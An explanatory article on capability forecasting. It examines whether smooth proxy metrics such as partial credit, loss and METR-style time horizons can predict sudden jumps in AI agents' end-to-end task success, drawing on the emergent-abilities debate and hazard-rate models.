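# Smooth proxy metrics as early signs of sudden success by AI agents

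## Why can an agent's success appear suddenly, and what would count as advance warning?

Smooth proxy metrics are graded measurements of how well an AI agent does on parts of a task, or on related tasks, which researchers use to predict when the agent will complete the whole task. Agents are usually scored by the share of attempts in which they finish the task. That share can stay near zero through several generations of models and then climb within one or two. Developers and governments want warning of such a climb before it happens. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe, often rest on the assumption that evaluators will observe precursors before a dangerous capability develops.

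An agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop, taking many steps towards a goal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model and a "harness", the program code around it. The harness repeatedly writes prompts, passes the model's commands to outside tools and returns the results, with no person steering. A programming agent might read an error message, edit a file and run the tests, then repeat this dozens of times. Agents also change the state of the system they work in and adapt to intermediate results, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes, so a bad edit at step 4 can still cause problems at step 40.

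Evaluators mostly score the outcome. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a generic set-up in which a verifier checks the finished work and returns 1 or 0, and optionally a graded score. End-to-end success means that the agent completes the whole task unaided and gets the 1. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 tasks, gives a good reason for being this strict. An output passes only if it meets every criterion, because each criterion is a must-have and work that misses one is incomplete.

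The drawback is that very different failures all score 0. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, describes a test of whether agents can reuse something they obtained earlier in a task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored poorly, but checkpoints along the way showed that it had mostly failed to reach the state it was supposed to reuse. Its final scores were therefore little evidence of how well it could reuse that state.

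### Emergent abilities

Sudden rises in performance puzzled researchers before agents were common. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In the paper's plots, performance stays near the level of random guessing as training compute increases, then rises. On a test of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, until scores rose at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose only at 68 billion.

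The threshold was therefore not a fixed property of the task. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size did not. They suggest better data and design differences as possible reasons. A forecast based on model size alone would have been wrong about when success would appear on these tasks.

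Flat scores have also led experts to suspect a model's design when more scale was enough to raise them. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, shown a single example, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and proposed trying a different kind of model at a similar size. PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3, later beat chance once Google scaled it to 540 billion parameters.

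These were tests with a single answer, and current models passed them long ago. The 2022 paper's discussion of causes remains more relevant. Wei and colleagues observed that all-or-nothing scoring of long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". A Stanford group soon went much further and argued that the choice of metric produces the jump, as Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* recounts. Wei and colleagues thought the scoring explanation was incomplete, because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

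### Fifty steps

For agents, compounding is easy to write down. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p given that the earlier steps went right, and any wrong step ruins the attempt. The probability p is the agent's per-step reliability, and the probability of end-to-end success is p^n. Ten steps at 0.95 already bring success down to about 60%, the example in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026). For a task of 50 steps the figures are these:

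| Per-step reliability | End-to-end success | Expected steps completed before the first failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 9 |
| 0.95 | 8% | 18 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 39 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 49 |

(The last column is a sum. The chance of completing at least k steps is p^k, so the expected number is p + p^2 + … + p^50, which equals p(1 − p^50)/(1 − p).)

Suppose an evaluator runs each of these agents 20 times. The agent with a reliability of 0.90 has a 90% chance of failing all 20 runs. If it does, its success rate will look no better than that of an agent that gets each step right only half the time. Counting the steps completed before failure would reveal the difference, since the first agent completes about nine and the second about one.

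At 0.95 the agent makes half as many errors and is 15 times as likely to succeed. But in 20 runs the evaluator should expect only one or two successes, and has a one in five chance of seeing none. The step count has also doubled, and 20 runs would usually be enough to detect that. The success test is limited by its resolution, which is the smallest success rate it can distinguish from zero. With 20 runs, the true rate has to reach about 14% before the evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

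At 0.99 the agent succeeds in about 12 runs of 20. Someone who watched only the success column would have seen a hopeless agent become fairly useful, while someone who watched the step count would have seen it rise from 9 to 18 to 39. Between 0.99 and 0.999, the step count has little room left to rise, but the failure rate drops from two runs in five to one in 20, which is the difference a user would care about.

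The step count is easy to misread, though. An agent that gets 18 steps into a 50-step task has only about an 8% chance of finishing it, even though it gets about a third of the way through. To get from one column to the other, the evaluator needs a link function, which is a formula or fitted curve that turns a proxy's value into a predicted success rate. Here, the evaluator uses the step count to solve for p, the per-step reliability, and then raises p to the 50th power. This magnifies any error in p, so if the true value might be 0.94 or 0.96, the forecast ranges from about 5% to 13%.

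The table has no dates, so suppose that each model generation halves the per-step failure rate, starting from a reliability of 0.80. Success on the 50-step task then rises over five generations as follows: 0.001%, 0.5%, 8%, 28%, 53%. The agent improves at the same steady rate throughout, but almost any test would score the first two generations at zero. Success on a 100-step task follows nearly the same path one generation later because, by a rule of thumb in Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

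Success can jump even without a new model, if the harness checks each step. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* calculates that if the checks catch and repair half of the errors and never spoil a correct step, per-step reliability rises from 0.95 to 0.975, and success on a 50-step task rises from 8% to 28%. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that, because one mistake can derail an agent's whole attempt, a slight fall in the error rate can produce a dramatic rise in success that looks like an emergent ability.

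This is an idealisation. Real agents sometimes recover from mistakes, and researchers have not settled whether errors become more or less likely as a run goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy falls within long runs, while *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes a 2026 conclusion by Ord that failure rates decline. The formula shows that success can rise suddenly without a sudden change in the agent, but it cannot show that any particular rise happened this way.

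### Smooth, correlated, leading

A proxy metric is a graded quantity measured in place of end-to-end success in order to predict it. Smoothness doesn't guarantee that a metric correlates with success, and a smooth metric that does correlate may still give no advance warning. People who recommend a proxy metric often cite its smoothness as if it guaranteed both.

A metric is smooth if a small improvement in the agent produces a small change in the metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats a pass-or-fail result as a threshold on an underlying continuous score. The score rises gradually, and the result flips when the score crosses the threshold. Smooth metrics are easy to find, because many quantities rise gradually as models improve. The average length of an agent's reports might be one of them, but most of these quantities have no bearing on whether the agent will finish.

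A proxy correlates with success when agents that score higher on it also tend to succeed more. But two quantities that both rise year after year will correlate even if they are unrelated, and a proxy that rises in the same month as success correlates strongly with it but gives no advance warning. Medicine has long dealt with this problem in surrogate endpoints, such as blood pressure standing in for heart attacks. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls for a strong association between surrogate and outcome, and also for evidence that treatments which improve the surrogate improve the outcome correspondingly. For agents, the equivalent of a treatment is a change in training or in the harness. If a developer starts training agents to collect partial marks, they may get more partial marks without finishing more tasks,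 even if the two rose together in every earlier model.

A proxy leads if it moves before end-to-end success does, and early enough to be useful. A leading indicator in the full sense also predicts when success will rise. Early movement shows that something is improving, but it may not support that prediction. On six of their emergent tasks, Wei and colleagues (2022) measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the correct answer. The loss improved smoothly among small models whose scores were still near chance, but they reported that it did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise sharply.

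The term "leading indicator" comes from the study of business cycles, where the standards are fairly explicit. The OECD has published composite leading indicators since the 1970s to give early signals of turning points in the economy. *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators* (Gyomai and Guidetti, 2012) describes how its statisticians choose the series that go into them. They look for series that turn six to nine months before the economy on average, with little variation in the lead. If a series turns within two months of the economy, before or after, they class it as coincident. They reject series that miss past cycles or signal extra ones, and they require an economic reason for any lead they observe.

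For agents, this means that a proxy has to meet three requirements to count as advance warning. It has to change measurably while end-to-end success is still too low for the test to detect. The link function between the proxy and end-to-end success has to be known. The forecast has to be fixed before the outcome is known.

The link function is probably the hardest to supply. While every agent scores zero on a task, the proxy may be rising, but a curve that takes off next year fits the zeros as well as one that takes off in ten years. The forecaster therefore has to derive the link from the structure of the task, as in the model p^n, or estimate it from easier tasks that agents have already gone from failing to passing. This assumes that the new task behaves like that model or like the easier tasks.

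To guard against hindsight, a forecaster should specify the proxy, link function, expected success rate and margin of error in advance. There are dozens of possible proxies and many curves to fit to each, so after a jump some combination will appear to have predicted it. A backtest, which uses older data to predict known results, is a weaker substitute because the person choosing the method may already know the answers. Hindsight can affect even the OECD's index. The OECD keeps the specification fixed between reviews, but when it changes the components it also recalculates past values, so a chart showing the index turning before past recessions is not a record of what forecasters saw at the time.

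Business cycles also recur, so statisticians can check one indicator against many turning points, whereas a particular task goes from unsolved to solved only once. To build a track record for an agent proxy, researchers therefore have to pool results from many tasks, including those where the proxy rose and success never followed.

### The proxies in use

The 50-step agent with a reliability of 0.95 and an end-to-end success rate of 8% can serve to illustrate most of the candidates.

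Some proxies measure progress within a single attempt. Partial credit is a score between 0 and 1 for the share of a task completed. *APEX-Agents*, for example, reports the mean share of criteria passed alongside its strict pass rate. If every step completed before the first failure earns equal credit, the example agent averages 0.35. A milestone is a defined intermediate state that evaluators can check the agent has reached. With a milestone after every tenth step, the agent reaches 1.4 of the five on average. Subtask scores are success rates on separate pieces of the task, which evaluators can also measure by starting the agent partway through. Step counts record how far an agent gets. *Prefix Executability* (2026) uses a similar measure, the fraction of all started runs that reach a given step with every tool action so far executable.

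Other proxies use repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k do. If its attempts are independent, the example agent has a pass@8 of 47% and a pass^8 of roughly one in 800 million.

Other proxy metrics do not use the agent's own attempts. The gold-reference likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to a known correct solution, and researchers usually report its logarithm, the log-likelihood. Training loss is a related average over the text that a model learns from, and it is higher when the model gives less probability to the words that come next.

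The remaining measures span many tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time skilled people need. METR fits a curve of the agent's success against task length and finds the length where the curve crosses the stated rate. If each step takes a person one minute, the example agent's 50% horizon is between 13 and 14 minutes. Forecasters can also predict a model's success on the agent task from its scores on other tests, using a link function fitted to earlier models that have taken both.

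## Is the sudden jump produced by the choice of metric?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported emergent abilities come from the way researchers score models. On their account, a model's chance of getting each small piece of an answer right improves steadily as the model grows, and an all-or-nothing score turns that steady improvement into a jump. They took emergence to mean sharpness and unpredictability, and they doubted both. Later experiments show that some jumps disappear under a smoother metric and others don't. Predictability is a separate question, because the timing of a jump may still be unpredictable even when the underlying change is smooth.

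### From steady loss to sudden accuracy

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so a loss of zero means the model was certain and right. Schaeffer and colleagues start from the earlier finding that average loss falls as a power law as models grow. For a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), they write the loss per token as (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. The probability of getting a token right is then p = exp(−(N/c)^α).

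Suppose the answer has L tokens and the scorer accepts only an exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, accuracy is about p^L, the same formula as for the 50-step task, with tokens in place of steps. An alternative score is the token edit distance, the number of tokens you would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. This is about L(1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises.

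To see the difference, suppose that the loss halves whenever the model becomes ten times larger, and that the answer has five tokens:

| Parameters | Loss per token | Probability of a correct token | All five tokens correct | Expected wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 2% | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
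| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The smallest model already gets one token in five right, but it would almost always score zero on exact match in a test of 100 questions. Longer answers shift the rise to larger models. With 20-token answers, the percentages in the fourth column would move down two rows, so the 10-billion-parameter model would score 0.03% and the trillion-parameter model 14%.

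Schaeffer and colleagues say apparent jumps can also arise when researchers use too few test questions to detect small models' rare successes, or test too few large models to see the shape of the rise. They concede that token errors are not independent, and they use the power law only as an illustration. Their argument depends on per-token performance improving steadily, whatever the exact formula.

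### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family, in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved steadily with size. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models beat chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

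In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) doubt that the choice of metric produces the jump. They point out that the plots with more test data use a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle, and they still consider that rise a jump. They also question edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000 even though its answer is only one edit from the correct one.

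The logarithmic plot shows that the small models' scores were not zero. Forecasters need to know this, because a curve through 0.1% and 1% contains information that a row of zeros doesn't. But the plot doesn't make the rise on the ordinary scale any less steep. The complaint about edit distance is fair if the metric is meant to measure arithmetic skill, but as a proxy for per-token accuracy, it only has to track p.

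Other developers had not opened their models to outside researchers, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 language tasks. They computed an "emergence score" for each combination of task, metric and model family by dividing the range of the family's results by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most five of 39 metrics showed possible emergence. They also checked a list of emergent abilities labelled by hand by Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergence, and found that over 92% appeared under two metrics: exact string match, and multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the model rates the correct option as most likely and 0 otherwise.

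Berti and colleagues object that the score had to exceed 100 to count as a jump. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. This objection weakens the count of five metrics but not the 92% figure, which is based on Wei's labels. The 92% is harder to interpret without the share of all tasks that use those two metrics, because a metric used on most tasks would show most of the jumps even if it did nothing to cause them. Schaeffer and colleagues have a partial answer, since BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to one task and the jumps did not appear under the others.

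They also rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score on tasks where multiple-choice grade had shown a jump, and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two possible outcomes, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability that the model gave to the correct outcome, so lower is better.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One family of small networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, with an average error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the reconstructions whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the count rose sharply at a certain size. They got a similar result by requiring a model to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump by itself. They don't show that metrics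 created the jumps reported in language models, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They write that language models may still display emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

### Jumps that remain under a smooth metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared each model's pretraining loss, its average loss on the training text, with its results on 12 sets of test questions. On eight of these, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss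 fell to about 2.2. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so performance depended on loss rather than on size as such.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam sets with continuous metrics. The probability that models gave to the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold and then rose. The Brier score, which they calculated by adding up the squared errors over all four options, improved earlier, but for a reason that had nothing to do with the questions. If correct answers are spread evenly over the options, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A gets a Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. The second score is half as high, which is better, but neither model has learned anything about which answers are right, so an improvement towards 0.75 is not a sign of ability.

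The same point undermines the LaMDA result. Du and colleagues calculated the Brier scores that pure guessing would get on the four tasks in Schaeffer and colleagues' plot, assuming that the plot divides each score by the number of options. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. If that assumption is right, the smaller models improved smoothly mostly because they learned to guess less confidently. In that case, the smooth metric moved before the jump without reflecting progress on the task, which is an awkward precedent for using such metrics as early warnings.

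*U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) offers an explanation for the flat stretch. Wu and Lo tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks and sorted the questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again, while performance on hard questions fell and then rose. The two trends roughly cancelled out until performance on easy questions began its second rise, at about the model size where overall accuracy began to rise sharply.

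One of their hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow" under the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave a probability of 18% to the correct option and 29% to one that would be correct without the "doesn't". A slightly better model can do worse on such a question, because it has learned the physics but still overlooks the negation.

Part of this pattern may come from Wu and Lo's sorting. They ranked questions by the scores of the models below the jump, so if those models became more confident without becoming more accurate, scores on the "easy" and "hard" groups would diverge anyway. The cancelling still matters for anyone who uses an average as a proxy, since the average can stay flat while scores change a lot in both directions. A continuous metric also did not always remove the jump. When Wu and Lo used a variant of the Brier score based only on the correct option's share of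 the probability, performance improved smoothly on a set of Persian questions but still rose sharply on arithmetic and MMLU, a large collection of exam questions.

### The part played by chance

Researchers usually train one model at each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models at each size differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a method that carried over to longer numbers, and the rest had not.

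Increasing model size mainly changed the odds that a run would end up in the better cluster. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs that got at least 20% of answers right rose more gradually. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where success first became possible. A researcher who trained one model per size might therefore see a sudden jump or a fairly smooth rise, depending on luck.

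To check whether exact match was causing the clusters, Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. The clusters remained. They also tested a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, reset the last layers of each to random values, and retrained them on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies split into two groups. The split was visible in accuracy and statistically significant under log-likelihood, but it did not appear in the loss on the training text.

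The second experiment is less impressive than it sounds because its two groups differed mostly in answer format. The copies in the lower group scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they failed to produce a valid answer letter. Resetting a finished model's last layers is also only a stand-in for training it again. The addition experiment is cleaner, but its models are tiny. Neither experiment shows how much luck affects the largest models, which developers can't afford to train 80 times.

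The survey by Berti and colleagues also describes two studies that support opposite answers. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the training data, models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share, or a critical model size, memorisation rose sharply, and the rise also appeared in validation loss, a continuous metric. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited model capacity. A model reduces its overall loss most by learning the common material first, and it starts learning the biographies only when they would reduce the loss more than further common material would for the same capacity.

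Sun and Wang (2025), on the other hand, analysed results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of them. This is good evidence that jumps are rare in the population of models as a whole, but weaker evidence about any one developer's models. If each family jumps at a different size, pooling thousands of models produces a gentle slope, just as the average over Zhao and colleagues' seeds rose more smoothly than the most common result.

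So the choice of metric explains some of the jumps, and probably most of those on short arithmetic. It doesn't explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found on exam questions, or the clusters among Zhao and colleagues' adders. None of these experiments tested agents. Compounding can produce a jump more easily in agents, because they work through long chains of steps. But an agent may also lack one skill that the task requires, and then it won't succeed until it gains that skill, however steadily everything else improves.

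### A smooth change with an unknown date

Schaeffer and colleagues call the improvement under a linear metric "smooth, continuous, predictable". "Smooth" and "continuous" describe the part of the curve that researchers have already measured, but "predictable" is a claim about the part they have not yet measured.

A jump that looks like emergence can sometimes be predicted from smaller models. Berti and colleagues quote results on three-digit addition from a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If accuracy is p^L, where p is the chance of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens, and loss follows a power law in model size, then the first two scores determine the curve. L doesn't need to be known because it is absorbed into the power law's constant. The curve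 predicts 72% for the largest model, close to the actual 80%.

However, this forecast is sensitive to the smallest model's accuracy. If that model's true accuracy had been 2%, the forecast would have been 56%, and at 0.5% it would have been 81%. If the test had been too short to catch any of its correct answers, the calculation would have produced no forecast. The calculation also uses hindsight, because researchers proposed its formula after seeing jumps like this one.

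The forecaster had two non-zero scores on the task itself. With only a proxy, a forecast depends heavily on the length of the answer. In the table above, someone who knows the loss per token perfectly, but thinks that five tokens must be right when the true number is 20, will expect 14% accuracy at 10 billion parameters when it actually takes a trillion. The forecast is off by a factor of 100 in model size, and a smooth loss curve would not reveal the error. For agents, the corresponding number is how many steps have to go right, which is hard to know in advance because agents can recover from some mistakes and not from others.

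The formula may also be wrong for the task. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found tasks on which success rose smoothly but accelerated in a way the standard formula can't fit. A forecaster who relied on that formula would have expected the rise later than it came.

Du and colleagues found the threshold at a pretraining loss of 2.2 by training models past it. Loss fell smoothly through that value, so they could not have identified the threshold from the loss curve alone. Other developers can't assume that 2.2 is the threshold for their own models, because loss depends on the training text and how it is divided into tokens.

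Two models can even have nearly the same proxy value when only one of them will go on to improve sharply. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who continued training Meta's Llama 2 to improve its Basque. They trained one version only on Basque and the other on Basque mixed with 20% English. The two became almost equally good at predicting Basque text. But the version trained with some English gained eight percentage points on Basque test questions between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only version never made a similar jump. The Basque-only version had lost much of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which did not show up in its loss on Basque text.

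Chance also limits prediction. If two training runs with identical settings can end up on opposite sides of a jump, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, even a perfect method can only give the probability that the next model will succeed.

Wu and Lo tried to forecast the jump using only models below the threshold. They fitted separate curves to easy and hard questions, averaged the curves, and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy missed it. But this was a fairly generous backtest, because they located the threshold by eye in data that included the jump and chose the shapes of their curves to suit the pattern they had already seen.

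A sharp change can also be predictable. Gu and colleagues derived a formula in which the critical share of biographies falls as a power of model size. If the formula holds for larger models, a developer could calculate when memorisation will suddenly begin, even though no metric would make the change look gradual. For early warning, a forecaster would prefer a jump that can be predicted this way to a smooth curve whose timing is unknown.

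### Thresholds that matter to users

Hu and colleagues accept that tests often have too little resolution, but they reject the claim that non-smooth metrics account for emergence. They argue that a substitute metric can't explain the sudden rise in the original metric, which is the one people care about. If someone needs exact answers, a steady improvement in edit distance doesn't change the fact that exact answers were rare and then became common.

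The strength of this argument depends on where the threshold comes from. In the image experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues chose the cutoff themselves. A different cutoff would have moved the jump, and nobody using the reconstructed photographs would have noticed anything special at either point. For addition problems, the threshold comes from how the answer is used. An invoice for $2,724 is wrong if the total is $9,724, even though only one digit differs.

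Many agent tasks are like the invoice. Suppose that an agent moves a company's customer records to a new database in 50 steps and corrupts them at step 49. It has completed 96% of the steps correctly, but the company may be worse off than if it had never started. If per-step reliability rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the success rate on such a task rises from one in 13 to three in five. This is a sudden change in what the company can delegate, even if the error rate per step fell smoothly. The same applies to harmful tasks, since an agent that gets most of the way into a bank's payment system has not yet stolen anything.

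On other tasks, unfinished work can be useful. A programmer may be glad to take over half-finished code, and partial credit then directly measures the value of that code. Evaluators can't tell which kind of task they have from the shape of a curve. They have to ask who will use the result and whether anyone will be there to finish or repair it.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. They think continuous or linear metrics are probably better for forecasting, and warn that evaluators who prefer an all-or-nothing score may need a lot of data to measure small success rates. An evaluator can use both, forecasting the strict score from the smooth one. The hard part is then finding the link function between them, which for agents depends first on how success changes with task length.

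## Does success fall smoothly as tasks get longer?

The argument about tokens depends on each token having a fixed chance of being correct, regardless of the earlier tokens. For agents, the matching assumption is that the risk of failure is the same in every minute of work. The average success rate over a large set of tasks falls smoothly as tasks get longer, but more slowly than it would if the risk were constant. Success on individual tasks follows a less smooth pattern, because an agent often passes a given task on every run or fails it on every run.

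### A half-life for agents

Ord's rule that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Ord assumes that an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next minute given no failure so far, is constant. These minutes measure how long the work would take a skilled human, as in METR's time horizon.

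If an agent has a constant hazard rate λ, its chance of getting through t minutes without failing is e^(−λt). This is p^n with very short steps. The agent then has a half-life, T50, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. The agent's chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/T50).

The horizons at other success rates follow from this. Setting 2^(−t/T50) equal to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of T50 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32 × T50. (As a check, the chance of getting through three stretches of that length is 0.8^3, or about 51%.) The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the half-life, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

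If the hazard rate halves every seven months, all of these horizons double every seven months. Ord calculated that the 80% horizon would then reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after it. The 50% horizon could then be used to predict when agents will complete tasks of that length reliably.

### How METR turns passes and failures into a length

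Ord was reinterpreting METR's data. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and defines its length as the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent then makes six separate runs at each task, and each run passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results against the logarithm of task length, so the chance of success at a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When β is 1, doubling the length of a task doubles the odds of failure.

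Each run is scored 1 or 0, but the horizon can take any value because it summarises about a thousand runs on tasks of very different lengths. A few extra passes move the curve slightly to the right. An agent that has never finished an eight-hour task still gets a horizon from the shorter tasks it finishes, so its horizon can rise while it still scores zero on a test of eight-hour tasks.

The drawback is that any forecast for eight-hour tasks then depends on the shape of the curve. This table gives expected success on eight-hour tasks as an agent's horizon doubles:

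| 50% horizon | Constant hazard rate | Logistic curve with β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 0.002% | 6% |
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 11% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 71% | 67% |
| 32 hours | 84% | 80% |

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent with a one-hour horizon 20 different eight-hour tasks, one run each. The chance of seeing at least one success is only 8% under a constant hazard rate, but 90% under the logistic curve. So the evaluator can't tell from the horizon alone whether the agent already succeeds at long tasks often enough to be observed.

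The two curves also imply different ratios between the 80% and 50% horizons. The ratio is 0.32 for a constant hazard rate and 0.25 for the logistic curve with β = 1, and it is lower still if β is smaller. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR reported that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which means ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. Ord used METR's first figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and judged the ratio close enough to 0.32 given the noise. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR's later estimates for the same model, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes those for OpenAI's GPT-5. The last row gives METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6:

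| Model and date of estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2026 | about 55 minutes | about 20 minutes | 0.36 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 |

The two estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fall on opposite sides of Ord's prediction, so one model's ratio is weak evidence either way. The low ratios for the newer models are harder to reconcile with a constant hazard rate, but part of the drop may come from the fitting. METR (2026) explains that a two-parameter curve can't fit short and long tasks separately. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the agent's 80% horizon can fall even though it is no worse at short ones. *Within-task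 hazards of AI agents* describes an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

Ord's one-year lag was still about right, at least for one-hour tasks. The 50% horizon reached an hour around March 2025, and the 80% horizon had reached it by February 2026. Two errors seem to have cancelled out. Horizons grew faster than Ord assumed, which should have shortened the lag, but the curve was flatter, which lengthened it.

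### Tasks an agent always passes and tasks it never passes

A success curve can be flatter than Ord's even if every task has a constant hazard rate. Suppose that an agent's half-life is 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the other half. Over the whole set, its 50% horizon is about 45 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 10 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. It succeeds on 12.5% of eight-hour tasks, and almost all of those successes are on tasks with the four-hour half-life. A forecaster who assumed a 45-minute half-life for every task would predict 0.06%.

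Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, then concluded in 2026 that hazard rates decline within a task. Fergus Hamilton had already reached a similar result by fitting Weibull curves, in which success is e^(−(t/s)^κ), s is a scale and κ is 1 when the hazard rate is constant. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Hamilton found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. The models' values imply ratios between 0.15 and 0.28, a range that includes most of the ratios METR measured.

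But the curve can't show how the hazard rate changes within a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon on a logistic curve, the hazard rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising, depending on how much tasks differ from one another. Repeated runs can help distinguish these cases. If each task has a constant hazard rate, two runs of a one-hour task will both succeed exactly as often as a single run of a two-hour task succeeds, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. If both runs succeed more often than that, the hazard rate is probably rising within tasks.

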